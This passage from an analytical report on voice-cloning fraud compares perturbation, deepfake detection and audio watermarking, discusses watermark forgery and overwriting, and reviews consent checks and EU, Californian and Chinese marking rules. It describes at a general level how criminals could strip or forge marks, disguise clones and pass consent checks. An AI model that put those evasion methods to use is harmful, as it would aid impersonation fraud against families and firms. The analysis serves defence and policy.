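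Chernin and Fetaya improved the Timbre watermark and measured the trade-offs of each change. The original watermark reader had an F1 score, where 1 is perfect, of 0.08 after the audio passed through EnCodec and 0.07 after it passed through one noise suppressor in heavy noise. Training with a neural codec and other distortions raised these scores to 0.99 and 0.82, but lowered PESQ, a measure of speech quality, from 4.02 to 3.06.

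They then recovered the lost quality in steps. They trained the reader to focus on the most useful moments instead of averaging over all of them, which allowed the embedder to leave other moments unchanged. After embedding, they removed the mark from the parts of the sound where it hurt quality most. Finally, they added an error-correcting code, which stores the message with redundant bits so the reader can repair some mistakes. The finished system had a PESQ score of 4.01 and F1 scores of 0.98 and 0.91 in the same two tests.

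The added robustness came with almost no loss in PESQ, but that score is biased in the system's favour because the software used PESQ to decide where to remove the mark. The ratio of speech to added distortion was 18.4 decibels for the finished system and 27.9 for the original Timbre, which means the finished system's distortion had about nine times as much energy. A listening test would show whether people notice it.

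*SSTMark* (2026) proposes marking speech at the level of meaning, using speech-to-text and text-to-speech models, so the mark does not depend on fine acoustic detail. Voice conversion keeps the words, so a mark in the wording should survive it. A few seconds of crying, as in the Martinez call, would contain too few words to mark.

### False marks on real speech

The software that adds a watermark works on any recording, including one of a real person. If a company publishes this software, anyone can put the company's mark on genuine speech. San Roman and colleagues also showed that someone with access to the software that reads the mark could create a false one.

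In *Yours or Mine?*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a related attack called overwriting, which replaces a recording's watermark with a different one. They tested it on AudioSeal, Timbre and WavMark and grouped the results by what the attacker knew.

| Attacker's knowledge | Original message lost | New message readable |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to the embedder | 99.8–100% | 100% |
| The design, but not the trained parameters | 98.4–100% | 97.2–100% |
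| Neither | About 30% to almost 100% | Not reported |

Yao and colleagues counted a message as lost if even one bit was wrong. This can overstate losses, because services may tolerate a few errors, but it makes little difference for AudioSeal, where about half the bits were wrong, which is no better than chance. In some tests of Timbre, only about 40% were wrong, so a trace of the original message remained.

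The result in the bottom row depends on how many watermarking methods the attacker tried. Adding a mark with one method usually left a mark from another intact, so a wrong guess usually failed. The attack succeeded almost every time because it tried three methods and the test assumed the original was one of them. The result provides little evidence about secret methods such as SynthID, which the study did not include, so it does not test Fletcher's claim that SynthID cannot be forged.

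The middle row matters most to companies that rely on secrecy, because it shows that keeping the trained parameters secret was not enough to protect the marks. Models with the same design placed their marks in similar parts of the sound even when Yao and colleagues trained them separately or on different speech.

These results show that a readable watermark message does not prove who embedded it. They do not measure how often an attacker could convincingly watermark genuine speech, because overwriting starts from speech that already has a watermark.

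False watermarks can harm innocent people. Someone could add a speech service's watermark to a genuine recording of a manager bullying an employee, which would let the manager dismiss it as a clone. A daughter's real call for help could trigger a synthetic-speech warning on her mother's phone. If the false watermark contains a customer's account number, it would suggest that this customer made the clip.

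Forged marks also make positive results less trustworthy. In the earlier example of 200 suspicious voicemails, the watermark detector correctly found marks in 27 clones. If someone had forged marks on three of the 100 genuine voicemails, one positive result in ten would be wrong. A longer watermark message would not help, because it makes only accidental matches rarer.

The speaker would find it hard to prove the mark false. If they produced an unmarked copy, an accuser could say they had removed the mark. A record at the speech service would be a better defence. Serra and colleagues describe systems in which the company stores a fingerprint, a compact summary of the sound, for every clip it generates. Finding no matching fingerprint would support the speaker, though heavy processing could also prevent a match. A company can't keep such a record for a model that people run on their own computers.

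Some designs make forgery harder by requiring a secret key. *MelShield* (2026) uses keys both to add a user-specific mark and to verify it, which reduces what an outsider can learn by testing altered clips. Serra and colleagues suggest keeping the embedder private while publishing the reader, but say this removes only some of the risk.

Cryptographic signatures offer much stronger protection against forgery than watermarks. A company signs an audio file's metadata with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. But converting the file to another format breaks the signature, and a phone call transmits only the sound. Signatures could help a newsroom that receives the original file, but not someone who answers a scam call.

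### Generators that never mark

A company that runs its own speech generator can watermark every clip before sending it to the customer. With a downloadable generator, the user controls the whole process. Watermarking is usually a separate step after the speech is generated, so a user with the source code can skip it and the generator will work just as well.

Embedding the mark deeper in the generator makes it harder, but not impossible, to skip. *MelShield* marks the spectrogram that a vocoder turns into sound, but because the vocoder needs no retraining, it can still turn an unmarked spectrogram into speech. Juvela's decoder adds the mark as it decodes, so there is no separate step to disable, but the old decoder, which adds no mark, can still decode the same codes.

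Developers also cannot recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. ElevenLabs could start marking new speech in 2026 because its customers use its servers. If the maker of a downloadable model adds a watermark to the next version, earlier versions will keep producing unmarked speech as long as anyone keeps them.

Watermarking by default, as Chatterbox does, is still useful because many people never change default settings and a careless criminal may not know about the watermark. Müller and Debus infer from Chatterbox that a large share of synthetic speech already carries a watermark, but one product's default is not enough evidence for that without figures on how much speech people generate with Chatterbox and with its competitors.

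No one appears to have counted how many voice generators mark their output by default. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) reports a systematic check of this kind for image generators. For voice generators, the evidence is mainly statements by individual companies, and companies that do not mark their output have little reason to announce it.

European law should increase the number of systems that mark their output. According to Conventus Law's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, providers of systems that generate synthetic content have had to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable since 2 August 2026, with a separate timetable for systems already on the market. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Given the results for own-voice conversion, a provider could probably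 meet that standard with a mark that a determined criminal can remove.

A future survey would have to measure how much each voice generator is used, as well as how many generators watermark their speech. If most scammers choose the same model that doesn't add a watermark, nearly all scam calls could be unmarked even when nearly all generators mark their speech.

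## Which attackers each strategy stops

A protection's effect depends on the criminal's tools, skills and recordings. Some criminals have an account at a commercial cloning service, and others download a model and run it as supplied. A few can alter a model or clean a protected recording. Some have recordings that the speaker never protected, and some have a person imitate the voice instead of using cloning software. A criminal can combine several of these approaches, for example by uploading an old, unprotected clip to a commercial service.

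Any of these criminals could have made the Martinez call, so it is a useful test. Suppose the daughter had perturbed the audio in every video she posted in the previous year, and her mother's phone ran a deepfake detector and checked for watermarks from the largest speech services. A protection prevents the fraud if it stops the caller from producing the daughter's voice, exposes the fraud if it warns Del Mastro before she wires the money, and helps trace the caller if it gives the police a lead afterwards.

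### Stopping a payment and tracing a caller

Of the three protections, only a watermark can help police trace a cloned voice to a customer's account. A perturbation gives police nothing to trace, and a deepfake detector can at best suggest which generator produced a clip. But because a watermark exists only in the sound, any mark in the Martinez call was lost when the call ended unless someone recorded it. A voicemail or a bank's recorded line might have preserved the mark.

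Detecting the watermark the next day would not have recovered the $5,400. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026), which classifies voice-cloning harms based on real incidents, lists delayed detection and reactive enforcement among the factors at the stage where harm occurs. To stop the payment, the phone would have had to detect the watermark in a few seconds of crying and warn Del Mastro before she reached the first wire-transfer counter.

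Identifying an account also takes a longer message than identifying a service. A company with a million customers needs at least 20 bits, which allow 1,048,576 different messages. Its customers would use about 95% of those messages, so a misread message would nearly always point to an innocent customer. If the watermark reader gets 2% of bits wrong at random, it will misread about 33% of 20-bit messages (1 − 0.98²⁰).

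With 40 bits, there are about a million possible messages for each customer. If the company assigns them at random, a misread message will almost never match any customer, so investigators will know that something went wrong. However, only 45% of messages would be read correctly at the same error rate, and a longer message is harder to hide in a short clip. An error-correcting code could fix some of the misread bits, but it would add still more bits to the message.

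The account may not identify a person either. Claburn, writing in The Register, reports that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked new users only for a name and an email address. A criminal can invent a name and create a new address. Paid plans also require payment details, but criminals use stolen cards. The service can at least close the account, which may protect other families until the criminal opens a new one.

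Police can also trace the payment and the phone call, no matter what produced the voice. The FTC names the Industry Traceback Group, which traces suspicious calls back through phone companies' networks, as one of the partners needed to fight voice-cloning fraud.

### What is known about fraudsters' tools

The public record contains little about the software, even in the largest recent case. The US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) announces charges against three men over an alleged scheme to defraud companies around the world. Its headline puts the total at $129 million, while its opening paragraph puts it at more than $100 million. Authorities arrested the men in Spain and the United Kingdom between June and September 2026, and US extradition requests are pending. Prosecutors have not yet had to prove the allegations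 in court.

According to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), the group emailed employees, often in accounting, posing as the company's chief executive and asking for help with a confidential transaction. On a phone or video call, the group allegedly used AI to mimic the executive's voice and sometimes the executive's image. The employee then had to contact a lawyer, also impersonated by the group, who gave payment instructions. The lawyer's role was to make the transaction seem legitimate, according to Woollacott's *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (2026).

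The department uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI, not for a particular product. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) reports that the release does not name any tools or explain how the imitation worked. The release itemises losses totalling about $31.9 million at six companies, a quarter of the alleged $129 million. That larger figure covers the whole operation, including the emails, forged identities and persuasion, so it does not measure how much cloning added.

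The alleged total is more than four times the $30.3 million the FBI recorded for AI-related business email compromise in 2025. This is consistent with the FBI's belief that its figures are too low, but the scheme lasted more than a year and had victims outside the United States.

Police have not publicly identified a tool in the Martinez case either, and Arshad describes the deepfakes in the Arup fraud without naming the program that made them. Because no tool is named in any of the three cases, they cannot show whether criminals prefer commercial services or downloaded models.

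Abuse reports from cloning services could supply some of the missing evidence, but each company can count only the misuse it notices on its own accounts. These counts would omit misuse of downloaded models and so exaggerate the role of commercial services in fraud. Court cases have a different bias, because they cover only criminals whom investigators have found.

### An account at a cloning service

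A commercial service can stop the fraud before any of the three protections matters by refusing to make the clone. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concludes that four of the six services in its March 2025 review failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. The testers used existing audio of a Consumer Reports employee, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). The table adds a November 2026 system described in *Alania-2* (2026).

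| Service | Check on consent | How a criminal could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo (2025) | User ticks a box or makes a similar statement | Lie |
| Resemble AI (2025) | User records speech live | Play a recording from a computer |
| Descript (2025) | User records a set consent statement | Have another service clone the statement |
| Alania-2, instant clone (2026) | User states that the speaker agrees | Lie |
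| Alania-2, professional clone (2026) | Live reading, matched to the speaker's voice | Possibly play a clone from another tool |

NBC Miami reports that Consumer Reports defeated Resemble AI's check by playing audio from a computer. It also says Descript's statement is difficult to falsify except by cloning the voice elsewhere, while IT Brew reports that users could easily bypass it. Both can be true, because an attacker could have made that clone at any of four competing services, which only required ticking a box. A strict check at one company therefore offers limited protection while others lack one.

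Consumer Reports recommended that companies ask for a unique spoken consent statement, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025). If the wording changes every time, a criminal is unlikely to find a recording of the speaker saying it, but cloning software can still produce it. Comparing the statement with the speaker's other recordings may not expose the clone, since most clones made from unprotected speech passed speaker verification in *RVCBench*.

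The review was small, and Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that it relied partly on information from the companies themselves, some of which did not respond. Its findings describe the companies as of March 2025, and their consent checks may have changed since. ElevenLabs has since started watermarking the speech it generates, a step Consumer Reports had recommended to companies, but a watermark does not prevent a user from lying about consent.

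*Alania-2* describes a new system with the same gap. The Turkish text-to-speech developer applies its stricter check only to professional clones, which are trained on the speaker's recordings. An instant clone, which would be enough to generate a few seconds of crying, requires only the user's word. The company stores this statement with the voice, which could help an investigation, but it does not yet watermark the generated speech.

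Perturbation might have spoiled the clone if the Martinez caller had used a commercial service. The method in *E2E-VGuard* (2025) worked on three commercial services, from ByteDance, Alibaba and MiniMax, without access to their models. The average similarity between the clones and the real speakers fell from 0.689 to 0.203, and speech recognition software made more mistakes on the clones. If the scores are comparable with SafeSpeech's, the new average is below 0.25, SafeSpeech's threshold for a successful clone.

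Even when a perturbation works on average, individual clones can still succeed, as some did in Xu's test with ElevenLabs. A service might also clean uploaded audio automatically to improve its product, which would weaken the perturbation even if the criminal had never heard of perturbation. The Martinez caller could have asked an accomplice to cry into the phone even if the clone had failed completely.

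Deepfake detection is most likely to work against speech from commercial services, because detector developers can buy as many samples of it as they need. The winner of the SAFE challenge caught nearly all unprocessed fakes from ElevenLabs. But a phone line and a very short clip would make detection harder, so a detector could plausibly have warned Del Mastro but was not certain to.

A watermark could also have exposed the call if the service added one, Del Mastro's phone could detect that company's mark, and the mark survived the phone line. Most phones currently couldn't detect ElevenLabs' mark during a call, because the company's public checking tool works on uploaded files. If Del Mastro had saved the audio, she could have uploaded it later, and the police would have known from a positive result which company to ask for records.

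### A downloaded model used as supplied

A criminal who runs a voice-cloning model on a home computer doesn't have to pass a consent check and has no account that a company could close. He can also test as many clips and models as he likes without anyone noticing.

A perturbation may still stop an unskilled user, who can do little when a model produces a stranger's voice except try another model. In *RVCBench*, SPEC stopped most clones from some programs but let most clones from others through. The caller could try several free programs and keep the best result, while the daughter would have had to choose her perturbation in advance.

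The choice of model also affects whether a detector can identify the call as fake. The detectors in *RVCBench* recognised speech from some downloadable cloners almost perfectly and did little better than guessing on others. The caller could run the clips through a free detector and keep one that it labels human, without understanding why it passed, although Del Mastro's phone might use a different detector.

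Most watermarks are present only if the developer chooses to add them. If the caller used Chatterbox with its default settings, a phone with the right detector could recognise the watermark and warn Del Mastro. The watermark would help the police much less, because every user of the default software produces the same one, so they could identify the program from it but not the person who ran it.

### The skill to clean audio or change a model

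A skilled criminal can clean the daughter's videos before cloning her voice and disguise the cloned audio before the call. Because generative cleaning often undoes a perturbation, perturbing the videos would probably only have delayed the Martinez caller.

To evade detection, the skilled caller can add noise to the clone or re-record it through a loudspeaker. These disguises take little skill and sharply reduced the SAFE winner's success. The poor sound also fits the story of a kidnapped woman calling from an unknown place. But the caller cannot be sure of evading a detector he has never tested, so it may still give a warning.

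Watermarking offers almost no protection against this attacker. He can delete the marking step from an open model, or remove a mark by running the clip through a voice converter set to the same voice. He could also add a false mark that leads the police to an innocent customer's account.

Few criminals may have these skills, but one programmer could package the cleaning and disguising steps into a tool that would give unskilled callers much the same results. The number of skilled attackers is therefore a poor guide to how many people can defeat the protections.

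### Recordings the speaker never protected

Perturbation does nothing if the caller has a clean recording of the daughter, such as a video she posted before she began protecting her recordings. Chief executives are especially exposed because many have given interviews and talks for years.

Clean recordings do not change how the software generates speech, so detection and watermarking results still depend on the tool. A watermark may help identify a clip from a commercial service, but only a detector can flag a clip from a downloaded model that adds no watermark.

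Private recordings can also make cloning unnecessary. An attacker could play the mother a genuine recording of her daughter crying, which would contain no synthetic speech for a deepfake detector to find and no generator's watermark. Someone close enough to have such a recording may also know the answers to personal questions, so the family would do better to rely on a code word or call the daughter.

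### A human impersonator

None of the three protections works against an accomplice who cries convincingly. The accomplice uses no cloning software that a perturbation could disrupt and no generator that could add a watermark. A perfect detector would label the voice human, which could make Del Mastro more certain that she was hearing her daughter.

Cloning matters most when the victim knows the voice and has time to doubt it. Arshad reports that the Arup employee suspected phishing but put his doubts aside because the people on the video call looked and sounded like colleagues. An unfamiliar human voice would probably not have reassured him as much.

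A scammer may need to imitate a familiar voice only briefly. In 2023, the Philadelphia lawyer Gary Schildhorn told a Senate panel about a call from someone who sounded like his son, crying and saying he was in jail after a car accident. A man posing as the son's lawyer then told Schildhorn to wire money, according to Axios. Schildhorn had not yet paid when his real son called. Even if software generated the first voice, a detector run only on the supposed lawyer's speech might have found nothing synthetic.

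The alleged $129 million scheme had a similar structure. Brinsa writes in *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* that the group generally used the names of real lawyers at large firms. An employee could find such a lawyer online but probably wouldn't know the lawyer's voice, so a person could impersonate the lawyer without a clone. One defendant allegedly kept a handwritten script for these calls. However, Bot Mutiny reports that prosecutors also accuse the group of using AI to imitate lawyers, so he may not have used his own voice.

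If employees asked whether anyone else had signed the confidentiality agreement, the scripted answer was that the chief executive had expected the question and that nobody else had signed yet. This discouraged employees from asking a colleague, who might have recognised the fraud without analysing any audio.

The group allegedly sought about $2.85 million from a New York investment bank. An employee authorised the wire, but the back office stopped it. Brinsa notes that the indictment does not include the reason. A month later, a bank in Rhode Island lost about $2.68 million to the same method. A second check on the payment can stop a human impersonator as well as a cloned voice.

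### Verdicts by attacker

The table assumes that the daughter protected her recent videos and that the phone checked the call while it was in progress.

| Attacker | Perturbation | Detection | Watermarking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account at a cloning service | Often prevents the clone | Often exposes it | Exposes it if the phone can read the service's mark; helps trace the account if someone saved the audio |
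| Downloaded model, as supplied | Sometimes prevents the clone | Sometimes exposes it, depending on the model | Usually does nothing; a default mark can expose the clone but not identify the user |
| Skill to alter models or clean audio | Delays the clone but seldom prevents it | Sometimes exposes it, less often after disguise | Does nothing, or misleads if forged |
| Unprotected recordings | Does nothing | Depends on the software; does nothing against a genuine recording | Depends on the software; does nothing against a genuine recording |
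| Human impersonator | Does nothing | Does nothing, and may reassure the victim | Does nothing |

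## Who bears the cost of each strategy

A protection that works well can still go unused, because the people who would have to go to the trouble of using it are often not the ones it would save from a loss. In the Martinez case, for example, the daughter would have had to alter her videos for years to keep her mother from losing $5,400.

### Speakers and the platforms that host them

Perturbing a clip to protect it takes seconds to minutes of computing, so the burden on speakers is mostly effort and reduced sound quality. They have to start before any threat exists and protect every new clip. Criminals will probably never try to clone most of these speakers' voices, in which case the speakers will have gained nothing from the protection.

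The loss of sound quality matters most to people who earn a living with their voices. If a narrator's audiobooks sounded as poor as the best-protected recordings in *RVCBench*, the narrator would probably lose work to other narrators long before losing any to a voice clone.

A platform could spare speakers the effort by perturbing every upload. Suppose, for illustration, that it receives 100,000 hours of speech a day. SpeechShield takes 0.40 to 0.56 times a recording's length to process it on a powerful graphics processor, so the platform would need roughly 1,700 to 2,300 of these processors running day and night. With Enkidu's reusable patches, it would need only about 17 machines like the one in Enkidu's test, not counting the work of preparing a patch for each user. But in *RVCBench*, most clones made from recordings protected by Enkidu still passed verification.

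If a platform perturbed the recordings its users upload, any reduction in fraud would save money for families and banks rather than the platform, and its audience would hear the distortion. Using the same method for everyone would also help attackers. They could upload their own speech, download the altered version and collect as many matching pairs as they needed to train a model that removes the perturbation. Platforms therefore have little reason to offer this protection unless their users demand it.

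### Banks, phone networks and the people called

Detection shifts the cost to whoever receives the call. A large company can afford the computing. A system with the speed Podonos reports for Pindrop would need about 3,800 hours of processing to check a million three-minute calls.

Pal, Juvela and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges in Protection against Deepfakes in Speech* that detection depends on continual adaptation to new speech generators. For each new generator, a detector company has to collect samples, retrain its model and check that the false positive rate has not risen. The detector company, not the generator's developer, pays for this work and passes the cost on to its customers.

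False alarms take up bank staff's time and delay honest customers' payments. They may affect some customers more than others. If a bank's detector often flagged genuine Arabic speech, as the SAFE winner did in one collection, the bank would repeatedly ask Arabic-speaking customers to prove who they are.

A phone network has less reason than a bank to screen calls for synthetic speech, because it loses nothing when a subscriber wires money to a criminal. The network would have to cover the cost of screening or pass it on to subscribers, while much of the benefit would go to banks and families. Both people on the line would also give up some privacy, including callers who never agreed to the screening.

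With detection, the person who receives the call has to stay alert and worry about whether the voice is real. If a phone wrongly labels a daughter's real call for help as synthetic, her mother may hang up.

### Makers of speech generators

Adding a watermark takes little computing power. At the speed San Roman and colleagues measured for AudioSeal, one graphics processor could mark a million short clips in about two hours, and most listeners would not notice the mark. The maker of the speech-generating software is also the only one who knows which clips came from it.

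The maker of a speech generator gains little from watermarking its output. Its customers already know that the speech is synthetic, and some would prefer speech that nobody can identify as synthetic, so a company that adds a watermark may lose them to one that does not. The watermark benefits strangers who receive suspicious calls, but only if a phone maker, network or bank pays to install a watermark reader.

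### Duties to mark generated speech

The EU requires companies that make generators to mark their output, whether or not doing so is profitable. Article 50(2) of its AI Act has applied to newly marketed generators since 2 August 2026, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave makers of generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026). For companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business, the Omnibus sets the maximum at the lower of the two.

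Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the maker of a speech generator must mark the generated speech and give people who may encounter it a way to check for the mark. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it generally have to mark audio files with both digitally signed metadata and an inaudible watermark. Phone calls carry no metadata, so only the watermark can help there.

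The code shifts several costs of checking from recipients to makers:

- Watermark readers must be free to use. A company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee to someone who makes very many requests, if its reader is expensive to run.
- A company that replaces its reader must ensure that the new one still recognises old marks. If it closes down, it must hand its reader to the authorities.
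- A company that runs its reader as an online service must delete each submitted recording immediately after the check.

Police, regulators, journalists and researchers always get free, unlimited access. Banks and phone companies are not on that list, although they are in the best position to check calls automatically. Small makers could therefore charge a network that screened every call. Large makers would have to run the checks for free or publish software that the network could run at its own expense.

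Recipients also don't know which company's reader to try. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to solve this problem, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). They can build a shared reader, route each request to the right company through a common interface, embed a publicly readable "signpost" that identifies the reader to use, or choose another method that works comparably well.

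Listeners still have to think of checking for a watermark. The Act requires makers to inform people by the time they are first exposed to the content. For watermarks, the European Commission interprets first exposure as the moment when a person decides to verify the content and opens the checking tool. Del Mastro would have had to suspect a clone and look for a checking tool while a man threatened her daughter. Building these tools into communication platforms would remove that step, and the code encourages companies to do so but does not require it.

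People who use AI professionally have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes, and the code calls for an audible disclaimer when the deepfake is audio only. Private individuals are exempt. The Commission counts any activity that regularly brings economic benefit as professional, so the duty would seem to cover career fraudsters who use cloned voices.

The guidelines leave two gaps that matter more for fraud. Free, open-source systems that generate speech must mark their output, but this requirement does not cover a model that someone else has to build into a system. Unauthorised use of a generator's output in the EU also does not by itself bring the company behind it under the Act if that company is outside the EU and does not offer the generator there. A criminal could therefore build a voice cloner from free parts, or use a foreign service that does not accept European customers, without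 any maker having broken the rules.

California and China divide the work differently. The table gives California's AI Transparency Act as lawmakers amended it in October 2025.

| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 |
| Who must mark | Makers of any size | Makers of systems with over a million monthly users | Online services that generate content |
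| Marks on audio | Machine-readable; under the code, metadata and a watermark | Hidden data identifying the maker, the system and the time | Metadata, plus an audible cue where people could be misled; watermarks encouraged |
| Duties of platforms | Encouraged to preserve marks | From 2027, large platforms must look for origin data and show it to users | Must check uploads for metadata and label them |
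| Downloadable models | Complete systems covered, bare components exempt | From 2027, download sites may not knowingly offer systems that do not mark | Rules aimed at online services |

China gives platforms the largest role, which helps people who hear a fake on social media but not those who hear one on a phone call. A Chinese service may leave out the audible cue if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling, but it must then keep a record for at least six months. Of the three, only California places a duty on sites that distribute downloadable models.

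The EU rules may already have influenced commercial services. By the end of July 2026, about 190 organisations had signed the code, including Google, OpenAI and Microsoft (European Commission, 2026). When the section for generator makers had 95 signatories, they included Resemble AI but not ElevenLabs, though the list was still growing. A company that does not sign has to convince national authorities that its own methods are adequate. ElevenLabs scheduled wider use of its watermark for July 2026, just before the first deadline, which suggests but doesn't prove that the law played a part.

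The quality of the marks is harder to predict. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, notes that no widely accepted benchmarks exist, so companies will at first test their own marks. The Act also takes the cost of implementation into account. The last deadline passed only days ago, so nobody can yet tell how strictly national authorities will judge those tests.

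The code does not require companies to provide deepfake detectors for unmarked speech, because its drafters considered that technology too immature to meet the Act's requirements. Banks, networks and the people called are therefore left to catch clones from generators that ignore the law.

### Who pays after a successful fraud

Reimbursement rules make banks pay for fraud they failed to stop, which gives them a reason to spend money on preventing it.

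The UK has gone furthest in this direction. Since 7 October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse most victims tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. They may deduct up to £100 and refuse grossly negligent customers, but neither exception applies to customers who were too vulnerable to protect themselves. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and small charities. It would not cover a wire to Mexico like Del Mastro's, or a company as large as Arup.

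In the United States, federal protection for electronic payments mainly covers those the consumer did not authorise. A parent who sends money herself, even under threat, will usually have a much harder time getting it back.

The earlier invented example of a million calls shows how liability changes a bank's decision. The bank's detector catches 90% of the clones it checks and wrongly flags 2% of genuine calls. Suppose each alarm costs $20 to handle and each correct one prevents a loss of $5,400, the amount Del Mastro sent.

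| Calls checked | Alarms | Cost of handling them | Losses prevented | Bank's share if it bears half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky only | 244 | $4,880 | $243,000 | $121,500 |
| All | 20,088 | $401,760 | $486,000 | $243,000 |

If customers bear all the losses, the bank saves nothing by using the detector, however well it works. If the bank bears half, checking risky calls easily pays for itself, but checking every call costs more than it saves. Even a bank that bore every loss would check only the risky calls, because finding the other 45 frauds would cost an extra $396,880 and prevent only $243,000 in losses. These figures exclude the price of the software and honest customers' time, both of which make checking every call look worse.

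Having to reimburse fraud victims gives banks no particular reason to favour any of the three technical protections. A bank loses the same amount whether the voice came from software or an accomplice, so it has reason to choose measures that stop both, such as holding unusual payments. The receiving bank never hears the call, so it can reduce its half of the cost only by noticing suspicious accounts, which doesn't involve analysing voices.

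A fall in fraud after October 2024 would not be enough to show that the UK rule made banks spend more on prevention, because many banks had reimbursed victims under a voluntary code since 2019, and the largest had already begun checking that the name on an account matched the intended recipient. Comparing firms would give better evidence. If the rule works as intended, prevention spending should have risen most at firms that had previously refunded the least.

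### The dispute over the burden on generator makers

The case for putting the burden on generator makers starts with their ability to act most cheaply. One judging question in the FTC's Voice Cloning Challenge was how to ensure that responsibility "matches the resources, information, and power of the relevant actors". By that test, a company that sells cloning is a better choice than a worried parent. The company can mark every clip at almost no cost, and it can require proof of consent before making a clone, which protects even people who have never heard of it. It also earns money from the technology that creates the risk.

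Opponents can reply that such duties affect only companies that obey them. Pal and colleagues treat watermarks and metadata as tools for settings where nobody is trying to deceive, and look to other defences against deception. That is a good reason not to rely on marking alone, but a weaker one for dropping the duty, because marking is a small burden and some criminals do use commercial services.

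The objection is stronger for open models. A few researchers who release a speech model for free may have no income to pay for a watermark reader, legal advice and years of support. Their watermark would also expose only criminals who keep the default settings. The EU's exemption for bare components protects these developers but leaves a gap that criminals can exploit.

California's rule for download sites avoids the need to pursue every developer, because there are far fewer sites distributing popular models than developers making them. It could still remove useful models whose developers never add a mark. Researchers would lose access to these immediately, while criminals could get copies from sites elsewhere with some inconvenience.

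Lawmakers could make companies that sell voice generators pay for fraud committed with their products. But this could discourage the companies from watermarking their audio, because a watermark is one of the few things that could link a cloned voice to a company. If victims could sue whichever company's watermark they found, companies that didn't add one would escape liability. Making companies liable for failing to check the speaker's consent or add a watermark would avoid this problem, because it would not penalise companies that did both.

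People who have lost their voices bear a cost that rarely appears in these arguments. If their speech aid generates a voice, the EU's marking duty appears to cover it. They do not have to announce that the voice is synthetic in private life. It is less clear whether their employer must add an audible disclaimer at work, because that depends on whether the restored voice would "falsely appear" authentic.

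Even an inaudible mark can expose people who rely on synthetic voices, because anyone with a detector could learn that a caller uses one and might guess why. Phones that warned about every marked voice would make this worse. Suppose that in a million calls, 100 contain a criminal's clone and 1,000 come from people with speech aids or from honest automated services. Even if every clone carried a mark and the detector never made a mistake, only one warning in 11 would concern a criminal.

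Phone makers could reduce this harm by warning only when a marked voice comes from an unknown number, or by letting owners switch off warnings for a saved contact. The second option would need an automatic call-back like Google's, or a criminal could fake the contact's number and avoid the warning.

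## Whether the strategies help or hinder one another

A family, bank or phone company could rely on protective perturbation, deepfake detection and watermarking together. A second protection helps most when it catches frauds that the first one misses. It can also interfere with the first. For example, a watermark on genuine speech can cause a detector to classify it as fake.

### Detectors and watermark readers on the same clips

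*A Comparative Study on Proactive and Passive Detection of Deepfake Speech* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared two deepfake detectors, AASIST and a version of it that takes its features from a large pre-trained speech model, with two watermarks, Timbre and AudioSeal. All four were trained on the ASVspoof 2019 training set. The researchers distorted the test clips in 17 ways and measured each system's equal error rate (EER).

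A watermark reader recovers message bits, so the researchers needed a way to turn these into a verdict. They gave every genuine clip one 16-bit message and every fake the opposite message, with each 1 changed to 0 and each 0 to 1. If sₗ is the reader's score for bit l, higher when the bit looks like a 1, the clip's score is

s = (2/16) · Σ qₗ · sₗ,

where qₗ is +1 if that bit of the "genuine" message is a 1 and −1 if it is a 0. A high score means that the clip seems to carry the "genuine" message. This method tolerates a lot of damage. If the reader misread each bit 20% of the time, independently, most of the 16 bits would be wrong in only about one clip in 680.

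Without distortion, both readers separated genuine and fake clips perfectly, and the detectors had EERs of 0.8% and 0.2%. The table shows the averages over all 17 distortions and some individual results.

| Distortion | AASIST | AASIST with speech model | Timbre | AudioSeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 17 | 23.8% | 12.4% | 8.9% | 24.3% |
| Time stretching | 66.5% | 44.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
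| Random frequencies removed | 43.3% | 33.1% | 2.9% | 24.4% |
| Room echo | 35.5% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| Random noise | 18.1% | 2.0% | 17.6% | 15.8% |
| DAC (neural codec) | 1.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 97.4% |
| WavTokenizer (neural codec) | 17.8% | 15.9% | 50.1% | 61.0% |
| Opus (ordinary codec) | 36.3% | 27.6% | 17.4% | 47.4% |
| Pitch shifting | 66.1% | 48.4% | 52.6% | 47.3% |

Time stretching, which changes the tempo but not the pitch, defeated both detectors but hardly affected the watermark readers. WavTokenizer damaged the watermarks much more than the evidence the detectors use. Pitch shifting by up to five semitones defeated all four systems.

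An EER above 50% means that the verdicts tend to be reversed. After DAC, AudioSeal's reader usually recovered a message closer to the opposite of the one embedded. In Juvela's tests, however, AudioSeal's marks were always detectable after DAC, probably because Juvela measured whether a mark was present, which can remain clear when the message bits are wrong. The DAC result alone adds almost six percentage points to AudioSeal's average.

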